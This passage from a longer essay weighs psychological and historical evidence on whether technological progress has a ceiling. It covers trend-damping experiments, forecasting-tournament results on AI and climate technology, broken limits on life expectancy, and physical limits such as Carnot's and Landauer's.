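Trend damping is the tendency to forecast a less steep trend than the data warrant, so forecasts fall below a rising trend line and above a falling one. Lawrence and Makridakis reported it in 1989. Trend damping looks closer to the bounded-progress view than exponential growth bias does, because people who damp a trend expect growth to weaken.

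The accepted explanation used to be anchoring, in which people start from the latest value, or from an average of past values, and then adjust too little for the trend. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) tested this against two alternatives in three online experiments. In one, each participant played an adviser to a company, saw 20 charts of its sales over 50 periods, and clicked on each chart to forecast sales in each of the next eight periods. Some curves grew steeper over time, some were straight and some were already flattening.

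Harvey and Reimers analysed forecasts from 662 people in this experiment. Participants damped most of the steeper curves, as expected, but they continued the two flattest curves too steeply, which Harvey and Reimers call anti-damping. Anchoring doesn't easily explain this, because someone who adjusts too little for a rising trend should always end up below it. Both errors were larger when the data were noisier.

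People's forecasts also depended on which other charts they saw. Two of the curves appeared in two versions of the experiment, and people forecast lower values for them when the accompanying curves were flatter. Damping may therefore have been just a product of the laboratory, with people drifting towards the average of the charts they had seen. An experiment with straight lines, in which 243 people could earn a bonus for accuracy, also suggested this, because people damped steep lines and anti-damped shallow ones.

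In the last experiment, Harvey and Reimers gave each participant only one chart of a company's profits or losses, so that forecasts could not drift towards an average of several charts. The 965 people whose forecasts they analysed still predicted less change than straight and accelerating trends implied. They also still predicted too much change when a trend was flattening, though this effect was weaker. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people already have an idea of how fast things normally grow, and pull their forecasts towards it.

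They also cite a 1983 study in which the psychologist Gideon Keren asked people in Canada and Israel to forecast food prices from a table of exponentially rising figures. Both groups forecast less growth than the trend implied, but the Israelis came much closer to it. Keren attributed the difference to the higher inflation Israelis had lived through. If he was right, people who have seen fast growth expect more of it.

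Harvey and Reimers did not measure what sort of growth each participant had met in daily life, so the conclusion depends partly on ruling out rival explanations. Anchoring is still one of these. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, describe damping as anchoring on the average of recent values and adjusting too little. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found that 521 participants extended straight trends in scatterplots precisely and with little bias, which doesn't fit well with the finding that people damp straight lines. The difference may be that a sales chart prompts people to think about how companies grow and a scatterplot doesn't, but this is a guess.

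### Damping may be good judgement

In the experiments, damping counted as an error because the computer continued each trend exactly as before, but real trends often don't continue that way. Harvey and Reimers list many kinds of growth that start fast and flatten, including animal populations, tumours, energy consumption, the spread of technologies and donations after natural disasters. Someone who has seen many such trends has reason to expect the next one to flatten too. Lawrence and Makridakis had already written that damping "appears to reflect a good deal of common sense".

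Statisticians have tested this directly by damping their own forecasts. In 1985 Gardner and McKenzie compared two versions of a standard forecasting method on 1,001 real series, one that continued the current trend in a straight line and one that damped it. Damping improved the forecasts at longer horizons, and a later comparison on 3,003 series confirmed the result. Damping more when the data are noisy also helps, and the participants in Harvey and Reimers's experiments did that without being told to.

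The usual formula for a damped forecast makes each predicted gain a fixed fraction of the one before, so the forecast levels off at a ceiling. A forecaster who ran it far enough ahead would predict bounded progress.

But forecasters use the formula because it reduces their errors over periods with recorded data. Comparing forecasts with those data cannot show whether growth stops at the formula's ceiling or merely slows for a while. So even when a damped forecast is the best available guess for the next few periods, it may be a poor one for the next few centuries.

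Technological capability has no obvious maximum, unlike the adoption of a technology or the growth of a tumour. The share of people using a technology cannot exceed 100 percent, so adoption must flatten at a ceiling known in advance, and a tumour's growth is limited by its dependence on its host. Individual technologies do level off, but their successors can keep overall capability rising. The case for damping comes mostly from experience with single trends, while the bounded-progress view is about all of them together.

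Damping also works against the bounded-progress view when a technology is already near its limit. If people pull every forecast towards a normal rate of growth, they should expect too much from such a technology, as Harvey and Reimers's participants did with the flattening curves. A general habit of underestimating progress would not produce that result.

### The end-of-history illusion

In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described what they called the end-of-history illusion. People say they have changed a good deal but expect to change little in the future. The bounded-progress view is similar, since in both cases a long run of change seems to stop at about the present.

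The comparison between remembered and predicted change is open to two objections, however. People may exaggerate how much they have changed, in which case their memories are wrong and their predictions may be fine. Predicting no change can also be sensible even when change is nearly certain. If someone's taste in music could shift in either direction over ten years, their best guess may be that it will stay the same.

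Technology is different because its capability has mostly increased, so predicting no change would be a poor guess. The illusion concerns personality, values and tastes. It might also affect how people think about society's machines and medicines, but the evidence for the illusion doesn't show that it does.

### How forecasts have compared with results

If people naturally expect too little progress, their forecasts of technology should turn out too low. Some recent evidence comes from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity and related developments. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

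The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Participants had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. The first three rows are benchmarks, standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems, and the last is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

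| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These are bad misses, especially for the superforecasters. But the four misses are not independent, because all four results came from rapid improvement in the same kind of AI system. A forecaster who failed to foresee that improvement would have got all four wrong.

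In the same tournament, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times as high and the experts' was 60 times as high. A general bias against progress would not easily explain such large errors in the opposite direction. Much earlier, the historian Henry Adams was also too optimistic when he expected progress to shoot up towards infinity by 2025.

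The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the tournament's forecasters with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate, but it still did not outperform extending the trend. Many of the tournament's questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which made the simple rules hard to beat. The result is therefore only weak evidence against damping, which had improved forecasts in the comparisons on thousands of series.

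Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the panel forecast how well AI systems would do on a set of hard programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best system to score 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

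The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A commenter on the article urged caution because the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier systems had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. By this count, the new model added two problems to those AI could already solve, a smaller advance than the jump in the score suggests.

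### Asking the same people about small and large effects

To study the bounded-progress view, we would want to ask the same people about both modest and enormous change. The panel's survey of April and May 2026 comes fairly close to this for AI. It used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panellists gave the probability that AI would reach each level by 2040.

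In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts on average gave level 8 a 35 percent chance, level 9 a 24 percent chance and level 10 an 11 percent chance. They therefore saw about a one-in-three chance that within 14 years AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, which counts as transformative change. The superforecasters' figures were almost the same, and the public's were lower.

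Someone who held the bounded-progress view about AI would put nearly all the probability on the lower levels, which the panellists on average did not do. But the averages do not show how many individual panellists did, because an average of 35 percent could come from everyone answering about 35 percent, or from a few who were nearly certain and many who gave it little chance.

Experts and superforecasters had also become less conservative since the institute asked the same question in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. One upward revision is an ordinary response to news. Upward revisions in survey after survey would be better evidence that forecasters start too low, because people who make good use of what they know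 should sometimes revise downwards too.

The public also expected slower progress on a more technical question, about when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The groups differed over when AI would reach this level, but all three expected it to.

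The form of a question can also hide the people we are looking for. Another of the panel's questions offered three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025), objected that even the slow scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence. A person who expected much less had no suitable answer. The question also asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, not how probable each scenario was. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics pointed out an error about this.

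In a 2013 survey on topics outside AI, Pew Research Center asked the same people about smaller and larger changes. The percentages imply that many respondents expected a cure for most cancers but not an average lifespan of 120 years. However, Pew's question, like the AI panel's, specified a date.

None of this research tests the bounded-progress view directly. For a direct test, researchers could ask people, without specifying a date, whether medicine will ever add ten years to the average life, then 50 years, then 400, and ask those who stop partway what they think would prevent the rest. The same people could extend some neutral charts and solve some compound-interest problems. If those who damped the trends most, or made the worst errors on the interest problems, were also the most likely to deny the larger gains, the psychological explanations would look much stronger.

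### What a psychological explanation can show

Even if such a test showed that everyone who holds the bounded-progress view does so because of a bias, progress might still be bounded. Someone who expects an epidemic to peak only because she cannot imagine very large numbers has a bad reason, but she is right, because the epidemic will run out of people to infect. Whether technology has a ceiling depends on physics, costs and human decisions, not on how well people understand compound growth.

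How much weight the intuition deserves depends on why people have it. If limited progress would feel natural whether or not a ceiling existed, the feeling is no evidence of a ceiling, and anyone who believes in one needs another reason. If people instead expect trends to slow because they have seen many flatten, as Harvey and Reimers suggest, the intuition is evidence about trends of that sort. It is much weaker evidence about technology as a whole, which nobody has seen reach a limit.

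Psychology can be used against belief in transformative change as well as against the bounded-progress view. In their last experiment, Harvey and Reimers found that people made higher forecasts when a chart showed a company's profits than when it showed losses, and they thought optimism was the slightly better explanation. A critic could say that belief in a transformed future is similar wishful thinking. That may be true of many people who hold the belief, but the transformation could still happen.

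## How have past claims that a limit was near turned out?

People may expect progress to slow because they have seen many trends flatten, so it matters how often past claims that a limit was near were right. Lists of failed claims are easy to find, but some of the best-known examples are distorted or invented, and some limits have held for decades.

### Frontinus and the patent commissioners

One of the oldest such claims is attributed to Sextus Julius Frontinus, a first-century Roman general who later took charge of Rome's water supply. According to Imperium Romanum, a website on Roman history, he "was supposed to say" that inventions had reached their limit long ago and that he saw no hope of further development. People usually trace the remark to his *Strategemata*, which Bill Thayer, who hosts the text online, describes as a checklist of more than 500 ruses for commanders. There, Frontinus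 is talking only about siege works and engines of war, but the version above extends his remark to all inventions.

The narrower claim was also wrong, because cannon eventually made Roman siege engines obsolete. But cannon came more than a thousand years later, so a Roman general could have relied on Frontinus's false claim all his life and lost nothing by it.

In 1843 Henry Ellsworth, the US Commissioner of Patents, told Congress that the yearly advance of the arts "seems to presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". The same report outlines areas in which he expected more patents, as Sass (1989) points out in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, so the sentence reads like a forecast only when seen on its own. Conversable Economist's *Exonerating Henry Ellsworth and Charles Duell, Former U.S. Commissioners of Patents* (2015) includes the judgement that it was "a mere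 rhetorical flourish" meant to emphasise how fast invention was moving. Time magazine, however, took it literally and added that many people of the day agreed with him.

A more famous sentence, "Everything that can be invented has been invented", usually appears under the name of Charles Duell, who was commissioner in 1899. Sass found no evidence that Duell ever said it. Duell's report for that year shows annual patents rising from 435 in 1837 to 25,527, and asks Congress to improve the patent system. Sass had seen the quotation in a company's advertisements in 1985 and asked the company for its source. The advertising manager referred him to two books. One, from 1984, had copied the sentence from the other, from 1981, which gave no source at all. (Errors creep into the corrections too. Conversable Economist calls Sass "Stephen" and has him working for General Motors, but he was Samuel, and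 he worked for General Electric.)

Neither commissioner, then, predicted an end to invention. Anyone who counts them as failed prophets is counting two mistakes that nobody made.

### Solar power

Published forecasts are better evidence than remembered remarks because anyone can check them against what happened. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a chart by A.E. Hoekstra that compares the actual growth of solar power with a series of forecasts labelled "WEO". The label almost certainly refers to the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*, though the essay expands it as "World Energy Organization". Year after year, the forecasters expected the boom in new installations to level off or even reverse a little, but deployment kept growing at the same rate.

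The forecasters expected the amount of solar power added each year to stop rising. This is a milder claim than saying solar power would stop spreading, but it can still produce a very large error. Suppose a country adds 10 units of solar capacity this year. If it adds 10 every year, it will have 100 new units after ten years. If the yearly addition instead grows by 30 percent a year, it will have about 426, and a forecaster who assumed steady additions would have missed three-quarters of the new capacity.

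These failures are closer to one failure repeated than to many separate ones, because the forecasts came from a single series and the same assumption seems to have spoiled each of them. The essay gives a similar example from the United Nations, which kept predicting that the fall in birth rates was about to slow. Both trends must flatten at some point, since a birth rate cannot fall below zero and solar panels cannot supply more than all of the world's electricity, but the forecasters expected the flattening too early.

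Forecasters who assumed that a trend would slow were using a method that usually works, since this assumption makes forecasts more accurate on average. But that average can easily include a few series, such as solar power, for which the assumption fails every time.

### The broken ceilings on life expectancy

Life expectancy is a better case to follow closely because experts gave exact limits and the records go back a long way. Wilmoth's *In Search of Limits* puts life expectancy at around 25 years for early humans and around 50 for the most advantaged countries in 1900.

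In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach. Together these rates gave a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years, when the American figure was about 57. Dublin had no data for New Zealand, where Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that non-Maori women had already passed this limit in 1921, with a life expectancy of 65.93 years.

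In 1990 the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues concluded that people aged 50 should not expect to live more than another 35 years on average, unless researchers made major breakthroughs in controlling the rate of ageing. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996.

Oeppen and Vaupel also plotted female life expectancy in whichever country held the record each year. It rose from a little over 45 in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan when they wrote, a gain of nearly three months per year. A straight line accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation. Over the same period, experts kept publishing limits on life expectancy, and those published between 1928 and 1990 were exceeded an average of five years after publication. Oeppen and Vaupel calculated that the record would reach 100 in about six decades if the trend continued.

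Dublin probably went wrong by making his estimate "in the light of present knowledge", which meant asking how much further the existing ways of preventing death could go. Before 1950, life expectancy rose mostly because fewer people died young, and gains from that source had to run out. Suppose people who survive childhood live to 70 on average, and the children who die do so soon after birth. If 20 percent of children die, life expectancy is 56. Cutting the share to 10 percent raises life expectancy to 63, and cutting it to 1 percent raises it to 69.3. Saving every remaining child would add only another 0.7 years, so better child health alone could never take life expectancy past 70.

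Dublin did not foresee a second source of gains, the rapid improvement in survival after 65 in the later twentieth century. A 65-year-old Japanese woman could expect to live another 13 years in 1950 and another 22 by the time Oeppen and Vaupel wrote. Her chance of reaching 100 rose from less than 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20.

A critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says* complained that Oeppen and Vaupel had applied mathematics to something "inherently biological" while ignoring the biology. This is a fair objection to their forecast, because the straight line describes 160 years of gains without explaining them, which makes it hard to know how long they will last. It is a weaker defense of the proposed limits, since Olshansky and his colleagues had considered what was biologically plausible, and people still passed the limit they proposed within six years.

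### The slowdown in life expectancy

More recent evidence gives more support to those who expected a slowdown. In 2024, Olshansky and his colleagues studied the eight countries that had the highest life expectancy in 2019. They found that gains in life expectancy had fallen considerably over three decades and concluded that radical life extension was implausible in this century, according to *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026). In 1990 Olshansky had based his argument on which reductions in death rates seemed plausible, but by 2024 he could point to a slowdown that had already happened.

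However, the usual measure of life expectancy can be misleading about how long people actually live. This "period" measure calculates how long people would live if a single year's death rates applied throughout their lives. A bad epidemic lowers it sharply for a year or two, even if most people born during that time go on to live long lives. "Cohort" life expectancy avoids this problem by measuring how long people born in a given year live on average, but it can't be known until nearly all of them have died.

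In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) used six methods to forecast the remaining deaths among people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Among people born from 1900 to 1938, cohort life expectancy in the leading country had risen by 0.46 years with each year of birth. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. All six methods instead predicted a rise of only 0.22 to 0.29 years, which is 37 to 52 percent slower, and none predicted an average of 100 for any group born up to 2000.

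The table shows which ages the slowdown came from in Switzerland, which was often the leading country. Each figure is the average number of years that lower death rates at a given age added to life expectancy from one birth year to the next.

| Age at which survival improved | People born 1900–1938 | People born 1939–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 5 to 20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 20 to 40 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
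| 40 to 60 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| All ages | 0.52 | 0.20 |

More than half of the slowdown comes from children under five, and the figures for that age group are observed, since everyone in the study was already older than that. Gains among people over 60 hardly slowed, but they were never large enough to replace the gains from fewer child deaths.

Forecasts of death rates have been too pessimistic before, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of their methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, most of whose lives were already on record. Several methods predicted shorter lives than people actually had. In the leading countries, errors of that size would explain between 13 and 79 percent of the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend, depending on the method. When they assumed that death rates would fall twice as fast as forecast, the average Swiss gain rose from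 0.20 to 0.32 years, still well short of the old trend of 0.52.

This is strong evidence of a slowdown, but not of a ceiling. Even the lowest forecast for the leading country adds about 2.2 years of life per decade. All these methods project existing trends in death rates, so, like Dublin's estimate, they cannot account for treatments that nobody has developed yet.

Bonnet and colleagues looked for signs of a limit by comparing 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. If lives were approaching a biological maximum, gains in life expectancy should slow first in the regions where people live longest. For the most part, they slowed more in the regions where life expectancy was lowest. In the lowest tenth of regions, women's yearly gains fell from 94 days in the 1990s to 39 days in the 2010s. In the highest tenth, they fell from 60 days to 44. Bonnet and colleagues call the gains in the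 leading regions remarkably stable, which seems too strong for a drop of about a quarter, though the drop was much smaller than in the lowest tenth.

They link the slowdown to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which became more common in large parts of Germany and France. People in the leading regions routinely survive those ages. So at least some of the recent slowdown seems to reflect regions falling short of survival rates already reached elsewhere, which a biological limit would not explain.

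None of this settles whether there is a fixed limit to how long a person can live. Saving children's lives greatly raises the average lifespan but doesn't change the record for the longest life. *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections* addresses the question of a limit with a separate measure, the highest reported age at death.

### How a series of S-curves can keep a trend rising

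When the gains from child survival began to run out, life expectancy kept rising because another source of gains was growing. Machines can likewise keep improving long after any one technology stops improving, as new technologies replace old ones.

The table below gives an invented example. Technology A has a ceiling of 100. Technology B starts at period 5 with a ceiling of 10,000, and technology C starts at period 10 with a ceiling of 1,000,000. Each has an initial value of 1 and follows the S-curve formula used earlier.

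| Period | A | B | C | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| 8 | 72 | 8 | – | 72 |
| 12 | 98 | 126 | 4 | 126 |
| 16 | 100 | 1,700 | 64 | 1,700 |
| 20 | 100 | 7,660 | 1,020 | 7,660 |
| 24 | 100 | 9,810 | 16,100 | 16,100 |
| 28 | 100 | 9,990 | 208,000 | 208,000 |

Someone who studied only technology A would be right that it was finished by period 12, but wrong to conclude that progress was finished, because B had just overtaken it. At period 20, B is slowing down and C might look like a poor alternative because it is only about an eighth as good, but by period 28 C is more than 20 times as good as B.

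But if C never arrives, the best available technology rises slowly from 7,660 towards 10,000 and levels off there. Someone who tracks only the best technology would see the same first 20 periods in both cases, so a history of successful replacements doesn't guarantee another one.

The air-speed record stalled because, after jets replaced propellers, nothing replaced the fastest jets. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the record's last gains to ramjets, engines that use their forward speed to compress incoming air. This is only roughly right, because the Lockheed SR-71, which set the record in 1976, had turbojets that worked partly like ramjets, routing some of the air around the core at high speed.

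The rocket-powered X-15 had already flown about twice as fast in 1967, but a bomber had to carry it into the air and its fuel lasted only a minute or two, so it could not replace a jet that could take off by itself and cruise. The essay suggests that a good engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last engines, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next kind, but somebody would have needed to know both to foresee the plateau.

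Error-correcting codes faced a firmer limit. These codes add extra digits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors caused by noise. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry data with as few errors as the user wants. For a common type of noise, the maximum in bits per second is B × log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the channel's bandwidth in hertz, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. If the signal is 15 times as powerful as the noise, a channel with a bandwidth of 1 million hertz can carry at most 4 million bits per second.

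In the 1990s engineers found practical codes that came very close to this maximum, so better codes can now add little on such a channel. Shannon's limit has held, and no future code will exceed it, because his argument covers every possible code, including those nobody had thought of in 1948. Dublin had no comparable argument about every possible way of preventing death.

But the proof applies to one channel with a given bandwidth and amount of noise. An engineer who doubles the bandwidth and keeps the signal 15 times as strong as the noise can send 8 million bits per second. Communication can therefore keep improving after codes stop improving, as long as engineers can find more bandwidth or stronger signals.

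### Kurzweil and Modis

Kurzweil and Modis disagree about what a series of S-curves adds up to, though Fisher and Severini report that much of the data in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came from Modis's early research on the complexity of large systems.

Kurzweil expects exponential growth to continue without end, which he calls the "Law of Accelerating Returns". He says this growth began with the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, continued through the evolution of brains, and will lead to a merger of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s.

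Modis argues that anything subject to competition eventually meets a natural limit or diminishing returns. Rabbits in a field multiply until they run short of food, and he expects technological progress as a whole to flatten because of the same sort of limit.

Kurzweil expects that there will always be another technology like C in the invented example, with a much higher ceiling than the last, and that it will arrive in time. The air-speed record shows that in a single field, the old technology can run out without a replacement arriving. This doesn't refute Kurzweil, whose law is about technology as a whole, because effort that no longer went into faster aircraft could go into something else.

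Unlike the rabbits in Modis's comparison, which cannot enlarge their field, people can sometimes find new resources or learn to do without old ones. The ceiling Modis fitted was too low even for internet use, which has a built-in maximum. Nobody knows the maximum for progress as a whole, and Fisher and Severini object that fitting an S-curve to it assumes what needs explaining.

Modis could still be right even if new technologies never stop coming. In the example, each ceiling is 100 times as high as the one before. Suppose instead that the first ceiling is 100, the second is 10 times as high, and each later improvement factor is the square root of the previous one (3.16, 1.78, 1.33 and so on). The ceilings are then 100, 1,000, about 3,160, about 5,620 and about 7,500, and they never pass 10,000 however many replacements follow. Whether there is an overall limit depends on how quickly the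 improvements shrink, which can't be determined from the number of past replacements.

### Why lists of wrong predictions mislead

A list of wrong predictions can include some that nobody made, as the case of the patent commissioners shows. But a list can mislead even if every prediction on it is real. Suppose experts make 100 claims that some limit is near, and 80 of them are right. A writer looking for embarrassing predictions collects 15 of the 20 wrong claims and one of the 80 right ones. In the resulting book, 94 percent of the claims are wrong, although experts were wrong only 20 percent of the time.

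Correct claims that a limit was near rarely make good stories. Someone who said in 1976 that the air-speed record would stand for decades was right, but there is little more to say. Many correct claims are probably never published, because engineers who know that a method is exhausted move on to another one.

It is also easier to show that a claimed limit was wrong than that it was right. A ceiling on life expectancy is refuted as soon as a population somewhere passes it, but one that has held for 50 years might still be passed next year. Without a proof like Shannon's, a limit is never finally confirmed, so the record of past claims can accumulate refuted limits but not confirmed ones.

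This affects even the careful evidence on life expectancy. Oeppen and Vaupel's average of five years covers only the ceilings that life expectancy had already passed, and they say that some of the more recent ones still stood. *The rise of maximum life expectancy* (Roser 2020) presents an updated version of their chart and repeats the five-year figure without that qualification. A reader could easily take it to mean that any new ceiling will probably fall within about five years. But the average excludes any ceiling that never falls, because such a ceiling has no date of failure.

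Failed predictions that a limit was near are entertaining to collect, and so are failed predictions of great change, such as Henry Adams's forecast of infinite progress by 2025. But a collection of failures doesn't show how often predictions of either kind come true.

To find out how often such claims prove right, researchers would have to collect claims that gave a number and a date before the outcome was known, then check each of them and record the result whether it was right or wrong. Some recent claims would qualify. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, make a prediction that anyone can check in 2038. They expect computer hardware to become at most about 100 times more efficient within 15 years, partly because they see no real successor to the transistor.

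Nobody has checked past claims on a large scale, so we don't know what proportion of claimed limits fail. It seems more useful to ask what each claim was based on. Dublin and Frontinus judged from the methods they knew, and people found others. The solar forecasters apparently assumed that growth was due to end because it had already lasted so long. Shannon had a proof that covered all possible codes, and the forecast that gains from child survival would run out follows from the fact that survival cannot exceed 100%. A new claim that a limit is near deserves more trust if it also applies to the alternatives to present methods than if it only shows that present methods are producing smaller gains.

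We also can't infer much about far higher limits from the ceilings that were broken. Life expectancy passing 65 and then 85 does not show that it can pass 120, let alone 500. Even Oeppen and Vaupel's trend line, which is based on 160 years of data and rises by about a quarter of a year annually, would take around 1,700 years to reach a life expectancy of 500.

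## Is there a ceiling that no amount of effort could pass?

A claimed limit on technology is hard to escape only if it applies to every possible method, and laws of nature are the best source of such limits. Most of the known limits they set are either far above present capability or narrower than they first appear. A capability could also be physically possible but permanently out of reach, perhaps because it is too complicated to build or because nobody could understand how to build it.

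### How a law of nature sets a ceiling

A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and gives off the rest to something colder. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot found that the share it can turn into work has a maximum. In modern terms, the maximum is 1 − C/H, where C and H are the cold and hot temperatures in kelvin, a scale that starts at absolute zero. An engine working between 900 and 300 kelvin can turn at most two-thirds of the heat into work.

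Carnot could establish this maximum without examining every engine. An engine that beat it could drive an ideal engine in reverse, as a refrigerator, and the pair would move heat from cold to hot with no outside power. The second law of thermodynamics rules that out, so nobody can build such an engine, whatever its fuel or design.

The best gas-fired power stations turn a little over 60 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity. Gas enters their turbines at around 1,600°C. At that temperature, Carnot's limit on efficiency is about 84 percent, so the stations could improve by a factor of less than 1.4. Hotter gas would raise the limit, but never above 100 percent.

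Computing has a similar limit. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is the Boltzmann constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations a second on 700 watts, or roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per calculation. If each calculation erases about a thousand bits, the chip uses around 240,000 times the minimum. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but about 18 doublings of efficiency would use it up.

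Carnot's limit applies only to heat engines. A fuel cell turns fuel into electricity without a heat engine, so it has a different limit. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation in reversible steps and erase almost nothing, though nobody has built a practical machine that works this way.

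Whether a limit supports the bounded-progress view depends as much on which methods it applies to as on how high it is. Someone who says that people will never live for 500 years needs a law that rules this out by any means, and nobody has derived one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't rule it out, because a living body takes in energy from outside and can use it for repairs.

### Showing that an unbuilt device is possible

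Researchers can also use physics to show that a device is possible long before anyone can build it. The engineer Eric Drexler calls this "theoretical applied science". As Bostrom describes it, they work out the device's properties from established physical laws, by calculation or computer simulation.

The physicist Richard Feynman gave an early example in his 1959 lecture *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, when he asked whether the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* could fit on the head of a pin. A pinhead is about a sixteenth of an inch across, so the pages would have to shrink 25,000 times in width and height. At that scale the smallest dot in a printed picture would still cover about 1,000 atoms, which is enough material to form it. Feynman offered $1,000 to anyone who shrank a page of text that much, and a Stanford student, Tom Newman, won the money in 1985 with a page of Dickens.

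The performance of a device described by a sound calculation of this kind is a lower bound on the ceiling, while a result like Carnot's sets an upper bound. For most technologies the two bounds are far apart, and the ceiling could be anywhere between them. Failing to find a workable design doesn't lower the upper bound, since somebody else may find one later.

The method does not always settle whether a technology could work. Drexler applied it in 1992 to machines that would build products by positioning individual molecules, and Bostrom notes that considerable work on this idea has not produced agreement about whether it is feasible. Showing that a finished device would work also doesn't show that people can build it with the tools they have. Feynman's dots were possible in 1959, but it took 26 years to find a tool that could write them.

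### The argument that growth must end

A broader argument does not depend on any particular device. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. If it continued at that rate for 10,000 years, it would grow by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰. The galaxy contains about 10⁷⁰ atoms. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) quotes Hanson's conclusion that each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

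Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, makes the same argument with slower growth. At 2 percent a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. He puts the number of atoms in the galaxy at 5.4 × 10⁶⁹, a deliberately high count that uses the largest estimate of the galaxy's mass he could find and assumes it is all hydrogen, the lightest element. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. After 10,000 years the growth factor would be about 10⁸⁶, or about 10¹⁶ present-day world economies per atom. Most of those atoms would also be out of reach, since light takes around 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

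The obvious objection is that economic value can grow without using more atoms, as when a better song or medicine replaces an old one. In Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan imagines a universe containing only one person and an excellent virtual reality machine that makes whatever the person thinks come true. If the person considers this a good substitute for reality, Caplan asks, why not say that their standard of living is infinitely higher than ours? Another critic, in Unenumerated's *Staving Off Cosmic Malthus* (2009), looks for more room for growth than Hanson's count of atoms suggests.

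A reader named Jordan Amdahl gave a good answer in a comment on Caplan's post. If the machine could grant infinitely many wishes and the person started with the most valuable, each wish would add less than the one before, so their total value might be finite, like that of the shrinking gains in the earlier example.

Karnofsky answers the objection at more length in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He supposes, very generously, that the best second of your life was worth as much as the world economy produces in a year. A year of such seconds would be worth about 300 million times the world's yearly output. If every atom in the galaxy could somehow be a person having that perfect year, 2 percent growth would reach this level in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

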